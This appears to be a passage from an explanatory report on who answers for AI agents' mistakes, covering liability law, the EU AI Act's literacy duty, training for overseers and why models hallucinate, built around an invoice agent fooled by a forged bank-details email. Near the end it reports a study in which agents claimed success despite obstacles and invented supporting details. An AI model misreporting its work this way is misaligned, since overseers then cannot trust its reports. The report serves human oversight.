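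Employees who can't refuse the tool are the hardest case for the argument. The clerk may be able to reject a payment, but that power means little if her manager expects her to clear 400 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves a little over a minute for each. Phoning the supplier for every payment, at five minutes a call, would take more than 33 hours. If the screen flagged changed bank details and five suppliers changed theirs on a typical day, calling those five would take 25 minutes. She could fairly be held responsible for skipping one of those five calls, but not for failing to make 400.

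The argument therefore works well for a business owner who picks an agent, sets its limits and keeps the profits. It supports holding employees responsible only for checks that they had the information, time and authority to carry out.

### The responsibility gap

If the clerk had too little control to be responsible for the payment, there may be nobody else who had enough. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this is the case with some machines. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would then be unjust to hold either of them responsible, so society must give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

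Agents built on language models fit this description fairly well. They may not learn from each invoice as Matthias's machines would, but they choose their own steps, which nobody can list beforehand. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about regulation, which generally assumes that people can foresee the risks of their activities and put controls in place.

One reply is that a person can foresee that something will go wrong without foreseeing exactly what. A company that lets an unpredictable system make payments knows that some may be wrong, and it can decide whether to take that risk. On this view, the company is responsible for the decision to use the agent. The reply is convincing for the invoice agent because criminals were sending forged bank details to accounts departments long before agents existed. The company could see that the agent needed a safeguard against this fraud without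 predicting its exact steps.

The reply is weaker when the type of harm is new. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for human agents or faulty machines depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took. If a careful company could not have foreseen a type of failure, using the agent doesn't show that it did anything wrong.

Other philosophers think Matthias's problem overemphasizes finding a culprit. Baum and colleagues, following work by Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, describe the main task as closing a "control gap", which means building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. This is sensible advice for designers, but it doesn't help a supplier who wants to know who will explain the missing €18,400.

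### The moral crumple zone

*Moral crumple zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the companies behind it.

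Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but the design of the automation had also shaped the situation they faced. Public accounts that focused on the pilots tended to miss the role of the design.

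The clerk could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the approval, the log shows her click, and the company can close the matter by sending her on another course. The company's earlier decisions, such as letting the agent change bank details and leaving the change off the screen, are harder to see because no single click records them. Matthias's problem can make this worse, because an organisation that can't work out who was in control may blame the last person who touched the payment.

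Elish's account is a limited guide to who deserves blame. It draws on a few accidents, which Elish calls "cautionary tales", so it shows how misplaced blame can arise but not how often it does. Operators also make mistakes they should answer for. If the screen had shown a red warning about the new account and the clerk had ignored company policy by not phoning the supplier, it would be wrong to excuse her just because an agent had prepared the payment.

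A company could also give the clerk real control, with clearer screens, more time and the power to stop the agent. This is better than removing her from the process. But requiring approval from someone who can't properly assess the process creates a person to blame without making the process much safer. Automation bias makes this outcome more likely the longer the agent performs well.

### Answering without being blamed

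Baum and colleagues separate answerability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, from being a fitting target of blame, so that someone can be held accountable without automatically becoming a scapegoat. Their main example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, and each refusal looks reasonable by itself because the slot is taken or the request came late. But most of the refusals affect students who want supervision, which she has a duty to provide.

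The students can demand an answer from her, even though she never saw the individual refusals. She might justify the pattern by showing that more urgent commitments came first. She might excuse it by admitting that her instructions should have treated students differently but arguing that she couldn't reasonably have known this. She could also show that the agent didn't cause the harm, or that preventing it wasn't part of her role. If she has no adequate answer, she may deserve blame.

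Baum and colleagues call this answerability "strict" because the group leader owes an answer even if she did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has an opportunity to avoid what they can't foresee. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader may have had no chance to catch a particular refusal, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm when she wrote and revised the agent's instructions. They disagree about whether this earlier chance is enough. It seems enough to require an explanation, which is a modest demand, but harder to accept as grounds for punishment.

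The account also covers cases where someone other than the overseer must answer. If the finance manager had written a rule that the agent must never change bank details without a phone call, and the agent ignored it, the provider would have to answer for building a system that didn't follow reasonable instructions. If the manager had written no such rule, the manager would have to explain why. Several parties can be fully answerable for the same harm, because holding the provider answerable doesn't make the manager any less so. Baum and colleagues therefore expect an abundance of responsibility, and the practical problem is deciding whom to ask first.

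This theory fits the clerk less well than the group leader. Strict answerability depends on an earlier opportunity to take precautions, and the clerk had no say in the agent's instructions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's policies may restrict what an overseer can write into those instructions. They also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, excluding cases where several people share oversight or the overseer is an institution. Most workplaces have one of these arrangements, so the theory offers them a useful principle but doesn't settle how much each person must answer for.

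Being asked for an explanation is also riskier at work than in philosophy. A clerk who has to explain an €18,400 loss to her manager may feel accused, and she could lose her job if she explains it poorly. Companies that want honest answers would need to keep the inquiry separate from discipline, at least until they know what the clerk could have done to prevent the loss.

Baum and colleagues also warn that written instructions and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", in which an organisation produces documents that give an appearance of control. They conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if they can't make it properly overseeable with current technology.

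### Spreading oversight towards end users

Organisations may nevertheless give ordinary staff more of this work, because central teams can't monitor agents continuously. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at particular moments, for example when they wanted to process a new type of data. Once a unit gave its approval, oversight largely stopped.

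This arrangement suits software that changes a few times a year. An agent generates far more events that might need attention, and referring them all to a separate unit would be too slow. Schmitz and colleagues therefore conclude that governance responsibilities must be "diffused towards the end-users", by which they mean the departments whose work the agents support. They report that most of their interviewees agreed.

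In the same interviews, however, officials said that staff outside the digital units often have limited digital skills and very heavy workloads, and that these staff see overseeing imperfect tools as a further burden. Schmitz and colleagues would keep some central oversight, partly because an agent may influence the judgement of the staff who supervise it. They also recommend designing oversight screens with non-technical staff, in the language those staff use at work. For example, a benefits officer could do more with the message "this applicant's income is missing" than with a confidence score.

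The study is small, and its participants came from a certificate course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably know more about AI than most officials do. The interviews covered existing structures for digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is a reasoned prediction. The study doesn't show that agencies work better when end users govern their agents. If agencies give end users these duties, they will also need to give them time and authority, or they will create the conditions that Elish described.

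### Who pays when an AI gets it wrong

Courts and regulators have generally refused to let organisations blame their own software. The best-known case involves a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that took action. Jake Moffatt relied on what Air Canada's chatbot told him about reduced bereavement fares when he booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline then refused him the refund the chatbot had led him to expect.

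Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of the website against another. A warning to "double-check all information" may therefore not protect a company.

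The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. As the law firm Lerners explains, the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him a false statement, and he lost money by relying on it. He received $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Because the claim depended on negligence, an airline that had taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate might have won. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. A 2024 post on Barry Sookman's blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

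Moffatt was an interacting user, and the company that ran the chatbot paid. Courts have been less sympathetic to lawyers who use AI in their own work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, a public database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred rulings worldwide on AI-invented material in court filings. Some involved people who represented themselves, and not every ruling imposed a penalty.

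The courts' strictness towards lawyers follows from the argument for user responsibility. A lawyer usually chooses the tool, signs the document and can look up a citation within minutes. Lawyers also had a duty to check their sources before AI existed. Only the signature applies to the clerk who approves the €18,400, so the lawyers' cases are a poor precedent for her.

Regulators have taken a similar view of organisations that run automated systems. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence and said that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

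California has written a similar principle into its civil law. Under AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't decide who is liable, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In a lawsuit over a misdirected payment, the wholesaler couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could try to show that the seller had supplied a defective product.

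According to Reed and colleagues, a model law on automated contracts from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, holds users responsible for the contracts their automated systems make, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If an agent for a 12-person office ordered 10,000 boxes of printer paper, the seller might have to ask whether the order was a mistake. The rule is binding only in countries that adopt it.

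British law is less settled. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, makes senior managers personally responsible for certain outcomes. Reed and colleagues report that the FCA's 2026 review of AI in retail finance left the question of AI autonomy to future reform of liability law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, opened a consultation in January 2026 on how existing private law in England and Wales applies to harm from AI.

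From December 2027, the EU AI Act will add duties for deployers of high-risk systems. These include monitoring the system, keeping its logs, ensuring the quality of the data they feed into it and suspending its use when they have reason to think it poses a risk. Reed and colleagues class most of these as duties to take care, while the duty to suspend is absolute. All of them fall on the organisation, although an employee will often be the first to notice a problem.

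Reed and colleagues also point out that rules of this kind can discourage monitoring, because a company that watches its agent closely collects evidence that it knew about a fault, while one that barely watches can more plausibly claim ignorance. Employees may face the same incentive. A clerk who reports ten suspicious payments creates ten records that someone could later use against her, so employers who want reports should make it safe to send them. Reed and colleagues propose that the regulated firm should remain primarily responsible, but that developers and suppliers who shaped the risk should share responsibility. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded their research.

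The EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. The product must have caused death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that the person didn't use for professional purposes. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

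The directive would not help the wholesaler, because it compensates only natural persons and doesn't cover a purely financial loss. The retired teacher with an agent at home might have a claim if a defect destroyed her family photographs, but not if the agent booked an expensive flight by mistake. She might have no claim even for the photographs if the agent is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which the directive exempts.

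### Terms of service

For losses that these laws don't cover, the contract with the provider often determines who pays. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for users outside Europe, required customers to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the wholesaler paid €300 a month for its agent under a contract with a similar limit, it could recover at most €3,600 of the €18,400, and only if it could show that the seller was at fault.

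A duty to check output, like IMDA's advice to double-check information, comes too late once an agent has paid a bill by itself. The customer can comply only by requiring approval before each important action or by restricting what the agent can do. If the provider doesn't offer those controls, the term holds the customer responsible for something they can't prevent.

The customer may also be unable to find out what happened. IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe, and that it may be unclear what information they use or how they store data. It advises organisations to demand disclosures about an agent's capabilities and data handling. Without logs of the tools the agent used, the wholesaler couldn't tell whether the agent had misread a genuine email or trusted a forged one, and would have trouble proving a claim against the seller.

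A contract binds only its parties, so these terms don't affect the supplier's claim to its €18,400, and a clause that makes "the customer" responsible refers to the clerk's employer. The Product Liability Directive also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability to injured people.

A large company can negotiate better terms, but a private user usually has to accept the standard ones or do without the agent. Open-source licences commonly disclaim all warranties, so the teacher may have nobody to claim from if her agent spends her savings. Her best protection is to keep the agent away from her main bank account, or to give it a prepaid card holding no more than she can afford to lose.

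## The duty to train users

Nobody has to teach the retired teacher how her agent works. The wholesaler's clerk is better placed, because IMDA and the EU AI Act both call on employers to help their staff understand the AI they use. IMDA recommends a fairly detailed syllabus, but it isn't binding. The Act imposes a legal duty, which the EU softened in July 2026, and leaves the content almost entirely to employers. Even the softened duty is unusual. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the Berlin think tank Interface, describes the EU as the only jurisdiction with a binding duty of this kind for the whole economy.

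### What AI literacy means

Article 3(56) of the Act, as reproduced by Eduverse, defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people make "an informed deployment of AI systems" and be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. How much literacy a person needs depends on their rights and obligations under the Act. "Informed deployment" applies more to a manager who buys an agent than to a clerk who is given it to use, and the clerk benefits more from awareness of the risks.

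AI literacy is different from skill with a particular tool. The clerk may know every menu on the approval screen and write instructions that the agent follows well, yet not know that the agent can invent a purchase order. An AI-literate person would suspect this of any agent built on a language model, including one she had never used. Interface observes that company training often concentrates on productivity and tool use, so a firm can run many courses without making its staff much more literate in the Act's sense.

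It is also different from professional competence, which for the clerk means knowing how invoices, suppliers and payments normally behave. IMDA treats this as a separate requirement for oversight. Its example is people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust, which a course on AI won't give them. The problem may be growing, since 58% of the AI-using office workers in a 2026 Microsoft survey, cited by Interface, were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier. Some of them had probably just become faster, but others may be handing in work they can't check.

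The forged email shows why the clerk needs more than one kind of knowledge. She needs skill with the tool to open the supplier's record from the approval screen, AI literacy to question whether the agent relied on an unverified email, and professional competence to know that she should phone the supplier before paying.

### Three versions of Article 4

The duty, in Article 4 of the Act, began to apply on 2 February 2025. The original wording, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to do their best to give staff, and others who operated AI for them, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to consider what those people already knew, how they would use the AI, and whom it would affect. The Act didn't define a sufficient level. According to *EU AI Act Article 4*, a guide for freelancers (Clemens, 2026), a training industry developed in response.

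The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) would have removed the duty from companies. The Commission and the member states would instead have encouraged companies to provide sufficient AI literacy, for example by offering training, information and a forum for sharing good practice. Training duties for deployers of high-risk systems would have stayed. The Commission argued that a single rule for every kind of company didn't work and was a burden, especially on smaller firms. It had consulted widely, but its panel for small and medium-sized firms drew only 106 written responses, and those concerned a whole package of digital rules.

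The final text kept the duty on companies but reworded it. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, and to consider the same circumstances. The European Union added that companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Governments must now help as well, so the encouragement proposed in 2025 survived as an addition to the companies' duty. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, has to recommend common objectives.

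Enforcement began on 2 August, six days after the new wording took effect. Clemens, quoting the European Commission's updated questions and answers, reports that national authorities can impose penalties and are more likely to act when they can trace an incident to a lack of training.

### Result and effort

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, describes the change as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. A duty of result requires a person to bring about an outcome, so a courier who loses a parcel has failed, however carefully he drove. A duty of effort requires only reasonable steps towards an outcome, so a doctor who treats a patient properly has done her duty even if the patient doesn't recover.

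These labels overstate the change. Under the 2024 wording, companies had to act "to their best extent", which already sounds like a duty of effort. The EU removed the target, which was that staff should know enough. An inspector could previously have asked whether the clerk knew enough and, if she didn't, whether the wholesaler had done its best to teach her. Now the inspector has to ask whether the wholesaler took measures that suited the clerk and her work.

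One good argument for the change is that nobody had a reliable way to measure whether staff had reached a sufficient level of AI literacy. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that the validated ones were designed for students and the general public, and that few had been through more than basic checks. A small employer would have struggled to prove that its clerk had reached a sufficient level, and an authority would have found it just as hard to prove the opposite. Trying to comply would also have cost a small firm more per person, because it has to work out what to teach for only two or three people.

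The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, doubts that a training duty is the right tool. It argues that rules like Article 4 tend to produce certificates that companies can show to inspectors. It would rather build AI into the training for each profession and make that training continuous. The criticism also applies to the new wording, since a certificate is a convenient way to show effort.

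The argument against the change is that it weakens protection for people such as the woman whose bank refused her a loan. She can't see whether the loan officer understood the agent's recommendation, and she has no say in how the bank trains its staff. A rule with a target gave her some protection, at least on paper. Under a rule about measures, the bank might be able to cite a training video that every officer clicked through and then forgot, although a regulator could still find that a video didn't suit the job.

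The EU said it wanted to simplify the rules without reducing protection. For the AI literacy duty, that aim is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the duty was a burden. If the old duty made companies train people better than they otherwise would have, weakening it probably leaves the people those employees deal with less protected. If companies did no more training than before, it's unclear why the duty was such a burden, unless they were spending money on paperwork. There was little evidence either way, because the EU rewrote the duty before enforcement started.

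### How the German regulator reads the duty

Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, enforces the Act in Germany and has published *AI literacy*, one of the more practical readings of Article 4. According to this reading, companies don't need a standard course, an outside certificate, an "AI officer" or advance approval from the agency. They can teach people themselves or pay someone else to, in any format, as long as they can give a plausible reason for their choice.

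The agency expects companies to give people a general understanding of AI, to consider the risks of the particular system, and to keep the training up to date. It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the systems the company uses, and then training people for particular roles. The duty applies to companies of every size and covers contractors as well as employees.

The agency also recommends that companies record what they taught, for how long and to whom, because, it says, a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. A company that fails to train its staff could therefore face an ordinary claim for damages. For example, the invoice agent might draft an email to one supplier and attach another supplier's confidential price list, and the clerk might approve it because nobody has told her that agents can pick up the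 wrong file. If the second supplier loses business and sues, it could argue that the wholesaler was negligent in giving her the job without training. A court would decide that question under civil law, and the supplier would still have to prove its loss.

A training record can also count against the company. If the wholesaler's file contains only a 20-minute introduction to chatbots from two years earlier, it shows that nobody taught the clerk about an agent that sends emails. A form confirming that she has read the manual can count against the company in the same way. In 2025, before the amendment, the European Commission advised that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient.

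### Stricter rules for overseers of high-risk systems

Article 26(2) goes further for high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants. The person assigned to oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could satisfy Article 4 by giving a clerk a good course, even if the clerk learned nothing from it, but it couldn't properly assign a recruiter who had learned nothing from hers to oversee the screening agent.

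Article 26(2) also requires authority and support, which training can't supply. A recruiter may understand exactly how the agent ranks candidates, but she has no authority if only her manager can overrule it. Support presumably includes enough time, although the article doesn't specify how much.

The EU AI Act doesn't define competence either, but Article 14 indicates what an overseer needs. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. An employer could easily turn this list into a course outline.

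In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission sought to reassure people worried about Article 4 by pointing out that these training duties would remain. But the duties don't take effect until December 2027, and until then the recruiter has only the softened Article 4. She may have to rely on it for longer, because a private employer that installs a screening agent in November 2027 and does not change its design might never have to comply with Article 26(2) for that agent.

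Interface proposes combining the two articles by sorting workers into three levels according to how they use AI. Everyone gets a general introduction. People whose jobs involve AI also learn the limits of the systems they use and how to check the output. People who operate or oversee high-risk systems need a documented assessment of their competence, which the employer reviews at least once a year or when the system changes.

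Interface's scheme is sensible for most offices, but it puts the clerk on the middle level because invoice processing isn't legally high-risk. She can approve an €18,400 payment to a thief, yet she would get less training than a recruiter drawing up a shortlist. The Act's risk categories reflect dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, so they are a poor guide to how much money an employee can lose. A company that uses the scheme would do well to put anyone who can approve something expensive or irreversible on a higher level.

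### Singapore's syllabus

The closest thing to a curriculum for the clerk comes from Singapore. For people who work with agents or oversee them, IMDA recommends training in the following:

- which tasks suit the agent, and when not to use it, for example with confidential data
- how to give it instructions
- what actions it can take, and what effects they could have
- how agents commonly fail, for example by inventing facts or repeating the same step after an error
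- new features and common mistakes, through regular refreshers
- how to report a wrong action, so that the company can improve the agent

The syllabus also covers tradecraft, the core skills of the job itself.

The item on actions would have made the biggest difference to the clerk. If she had known that the agent could change a supplier's bank details based on an email, she would have had a reason to check the account number, even though the approval screen didn't show it. A general course on AI wouldn't have taught her this or much of the rest of the list, because those details depend on how her company set up the agent.

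One of IMDA's case studies gives an example of such specific training. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, says it teaches recruiters that its agents can misinterpret unusual career paths and that the agents' assessments are less certain for candidates with little data. Recruiters who know this can spend more time on those candidates and less on the others.

When Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) introduced two coding agents in October 2025, it limited access to its own employees, partly because they were a small enough group to train. Developers in other agencies will get access later. An employer that ties access to training has a strong incentive to train people, since those it hasn't trained can't use the software it is paying for.

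It is fair to require users to attend training as long as their employer offers it during working hours and in a form they can follow. If the employer never arranged any, the user hasn't neglected this duty.

The syllabus leaves out how long the training should take and how a company should check whether users have learned from it. IMDA does suggest tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, but those figures are hard to interpret alone, because a clerk who never rejects a payment may be inattentive or may be reviewing an agent that makes few mistakes.

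### How the training duties compare

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Interface notes that the framework never mentions AI literacy but recommends training people in the risks relevant to their duties. The framework also recommends that organisations define and assess the proficiency of an AI system's operators.

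Governments have since added guidance. In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published a four-step plan for companies that must comply with Article 4, according to SAIG, a Dutch training company. Britain has no such duty, but Skills England, a government agency, has published a benchmark for AI courses. The British government also wants to train 10 million workers by 2030 with help from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

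| Framework | Who should be trained | In what | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (2026 wording) | Staff and contractors who use AI for a company | Whatever suits the person, the system and the people affected | Yes | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers of high-risk systems | Competent oversight of that system | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses | National authorities |
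| Singapore framework (2026) | People who work with agents or oversee them | The syllabus above | No | The company itself |
| NIST framework (2023) | Staff and partner organisations | AI risks relevant to their duties | No | The organisation itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Anyone whose work affects how the organisation's AI performs | Whatever competence that work requires | Only if a contract requires it | An outside auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate |
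| Dutch guidance (2025) | Staff of companies under Article 4 | Needs and goals that each company sets for itself | No, but the duty behind it is | The company evaluates its own programme |
| Skills England benchmark (2026) | Any worker who takes a course | Technical, non-technical and responsible-use skills | No | Courses are assessed, and people who finish them get a digital badge |

The voluntary ISO standard is stricter than Article 4 in one respect. An organisation that wants the certificate has to work out what competence each job needs, make sure people have it and keep evidence. Even if the wholesaler had supported the development of the clerk's literacy, an auditor could still ask whether she was competent.

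None of these frameworks specifies a test in which a person must find a mistake in an agent's work. The British badge comes closest to a portable qualification, but it shows only that someone has completed a course. Interface advises against certifying AI literacy until there are validated ways to measure it, because an early certificate could become a formality.

### How many workers have had training

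Surveys suggest that most workers had received little or no AI training by 2025. A survey by Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, found that only 15% of workers in eleven EU countries had taken part in any education or training to build their AI skills in the previous year, according to the software company Scilife. Cedefop collected the answers in 2024, before Article 4 applied, so the figure is a baseline and can't show whether the duty has worked.

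Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. In their report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 39% of respondents said they had some AI training, a higher figure than Cedefop's. Much of the gap could come from the questions, because Cedefop asked about a single year, while Gillespie and colleagues asked about any training, including at school or university. In Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2025), 36% of more than 10,000 employees surveyed in 11 countries thought their training was sufficient.

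These surveys cover AI in general, and agents were still rare at the time. Only 13% of employees in the Boston Consulting Group survey said agents were part of their company's workflows. Most surveys count an employee who once spent an hour learning to write chatbot prompts as trained, but that employee may know nothing about approving an agent's payments. The share of overseers who have been trained to oversee agents could therefore be well below any of these figures.

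AI use has also grown quickly since then. Interface quotes Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Training may have grown too. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey, 77% of employers planned to train staff to work alongside AI, but employers can easily announce such plans and then postpone them.

### A ten-person firm adopts the invoice agent

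Suppose a German importer of bicycle parts buys the same invoice agent as the wholesaler. The importer has ten employees: the owner, an office manager who will approve payments, two salespeople and six warehouse workers. A freelance bookkeeper who comes in every Thursday will also use the agent.

The importer is a deployer, and Article 4 has no exemption for small firms, so the importer has to support the AI literacy of the office manager, the bookkeeper and, if he uses the agent himself, the owner. The bookkeeper counts even though she isn't an employee, because she operates the agent on the firm's behalf. Article 26(2) doesn't apply to invoice processing.

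The salespeople don't use the invoice agent, but Article 4 covers them as well because they use a chatbot to translate emails to customers. Clemens reports that the European Commission gives a nearly identical example and says that such staff should know about hallucination. The warehouse staff don't use AI, so on the Bundesnetzagentur's reading the duty doesn't cover them, although Interface would give them a general introduction too.

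The owner could train the office manager and the bookkeeper himself, without buying a course. After an afternoon of preparation, he could spend an hour going through IMDA's syllabus with them, using the firm's own invoices. They would need to know that the agent may not handle disputed bills, that it can edit supplier records, and that a made-up order number can look normal. They should also agree on a few rules, such as phoning a supplier whose bank details have changed, and on whom to call at the agent's vendor.

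A ten-person firm has no product team to educate its users, so the seller is the obvious substitute. The owner should ask for a training session before signing the contract, when buyers have the most bargaining power. The owner should also ask that the session cover what the agent gets wrong, since a salesperson may prefer to talk about how much time it saves. For the basics, the firm can use free online courses or one of the roughly 100 AI trainers whom the Bundesnetzagentur recommends to small German companies.

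Training the three of them would cost a modest €400 in the first year. This covers four hours of preparation and six hours of training, with each person spending an hour at the start and 15 minutes every quarter on refreshers, at a labour cost of €40 an hour. The training would pay for itself if it reduced the firm's yearly risk of losing €18,400 by a little over two percentage points. Whether an hour of teaching can do that depends on how reliably trained people catch an agent's errors in practice.

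Clemens suggests that freelancers write a one-page note on which AI tools they use, what could go wrong and what they do about it, and keep a dated list of what they have learned. The importer could reasonably do the same, adding the names of those who attended training. This isn't an official template, and an authority might expect more from a firm whose agent can move money than from someone who uses a chatbot to draft proposals.

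If the owner later wanted an agent to screen job applicants, he would have to choose its overseer more carefully. Once Article 26(2) applied to the agent, the overseer would need both training and the authority to overrule it. The owner has that authority but may be too busy to learn how the agent works. The office manager might have the training but could overrule the agent only if he gave her the authority.

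Holiday cover is a more immediate problem. When the office manager goes away for two weeks in August, someone from the warehouse may take over the approvals. Article 4 covers that person because they use AI on the firm's behalf, and a newcomer is an easier target for criminals who send forged bank details. The owner should train a deputy before the summer, or have the agent hold its payments until the manager is back.

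## Hallucination and other failures that users are taught to recognise

A made-up order number can look normal. An office manager at an importer, warned of this by the owner, may well ask why software that writes good letters would invent a number. IMDA's training syllabus covers hallucination and loops, and IMDA also wants overseers to recognise inconsistent reasoning and reliance on outdated policies.

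### Why language models make things up

A language model learns from a collection of text to produce more text like it. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has barely seen a person's birthday can produce a plausible but wrong date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

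Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage of training leads models to produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof links writing to sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose someone uses the model to sort an equal mix of the two, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false output when writing is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes, provided its probabilities are well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Birthdays meet the second condition, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

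Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce hallucination, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average minus 0.8. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who grade answers during training also often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible but made-up answer can earn a higher reward than admitting ignorance.

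It's unclear how far developers can reduce hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can answer every possible question correctly, but also evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The two findings are compatible, because a model could decline questions it can't answer correctly. But a model that declined every question would be useless, even though it would never hallucinate.

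A wrong purchase order number, like a wrong birthday, can look as plausible as the right one, and there are thousands of wrong numbers to choose from. The invoice agent can look the number up, so it seldom needs to guess. If the lookup fails, the agent may fill the empty field with an invented number.

### Hallucination, error, outdated information and deception

Suppose the clerk asks the agent when an invoice dated 5 March is due, and it gives the wrong date. If the supplier allows 30 days and the agent answers 3 April, it has miscounted by a day, which is an ordinary error. If it applies 60-day terms from a contract the supplier has since replaced, it has used outdated information, and the clerk can find the old contract on file. If no terms are on file and the agent says the supplier allows 45 days, it has hallucinated.

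*Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, also separates unchecked assumptions from hallucinations. The clerk would see the same date whether the agent assumed 30 days because most suppliers allow it or made up 30 days as this supplier's terms.

A false statement counts as deception only if it is meant to mislead, which is hard to establish from outside. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on tasks that put them under pressure. In one case an agent ran into an obstacle but still reported success. Some reports included invented supporting details that the execution records contradicted. The study suggests that models may differ partly in how readily they report an intended or unfinished action as a success, which would be closer to bad calibration than to lying.

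Developers need to know which explanation is right because the remedies differ. Either way, the clerk can check the agent's report against a record that the agent didn't write.

### What changes when the model acts

A chatbot's hallucination is a false statement, which does no harm until somebody believes it. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes agent hallucinations as false or mistaken operations that can arise at any stage of the work and spread to later stages.

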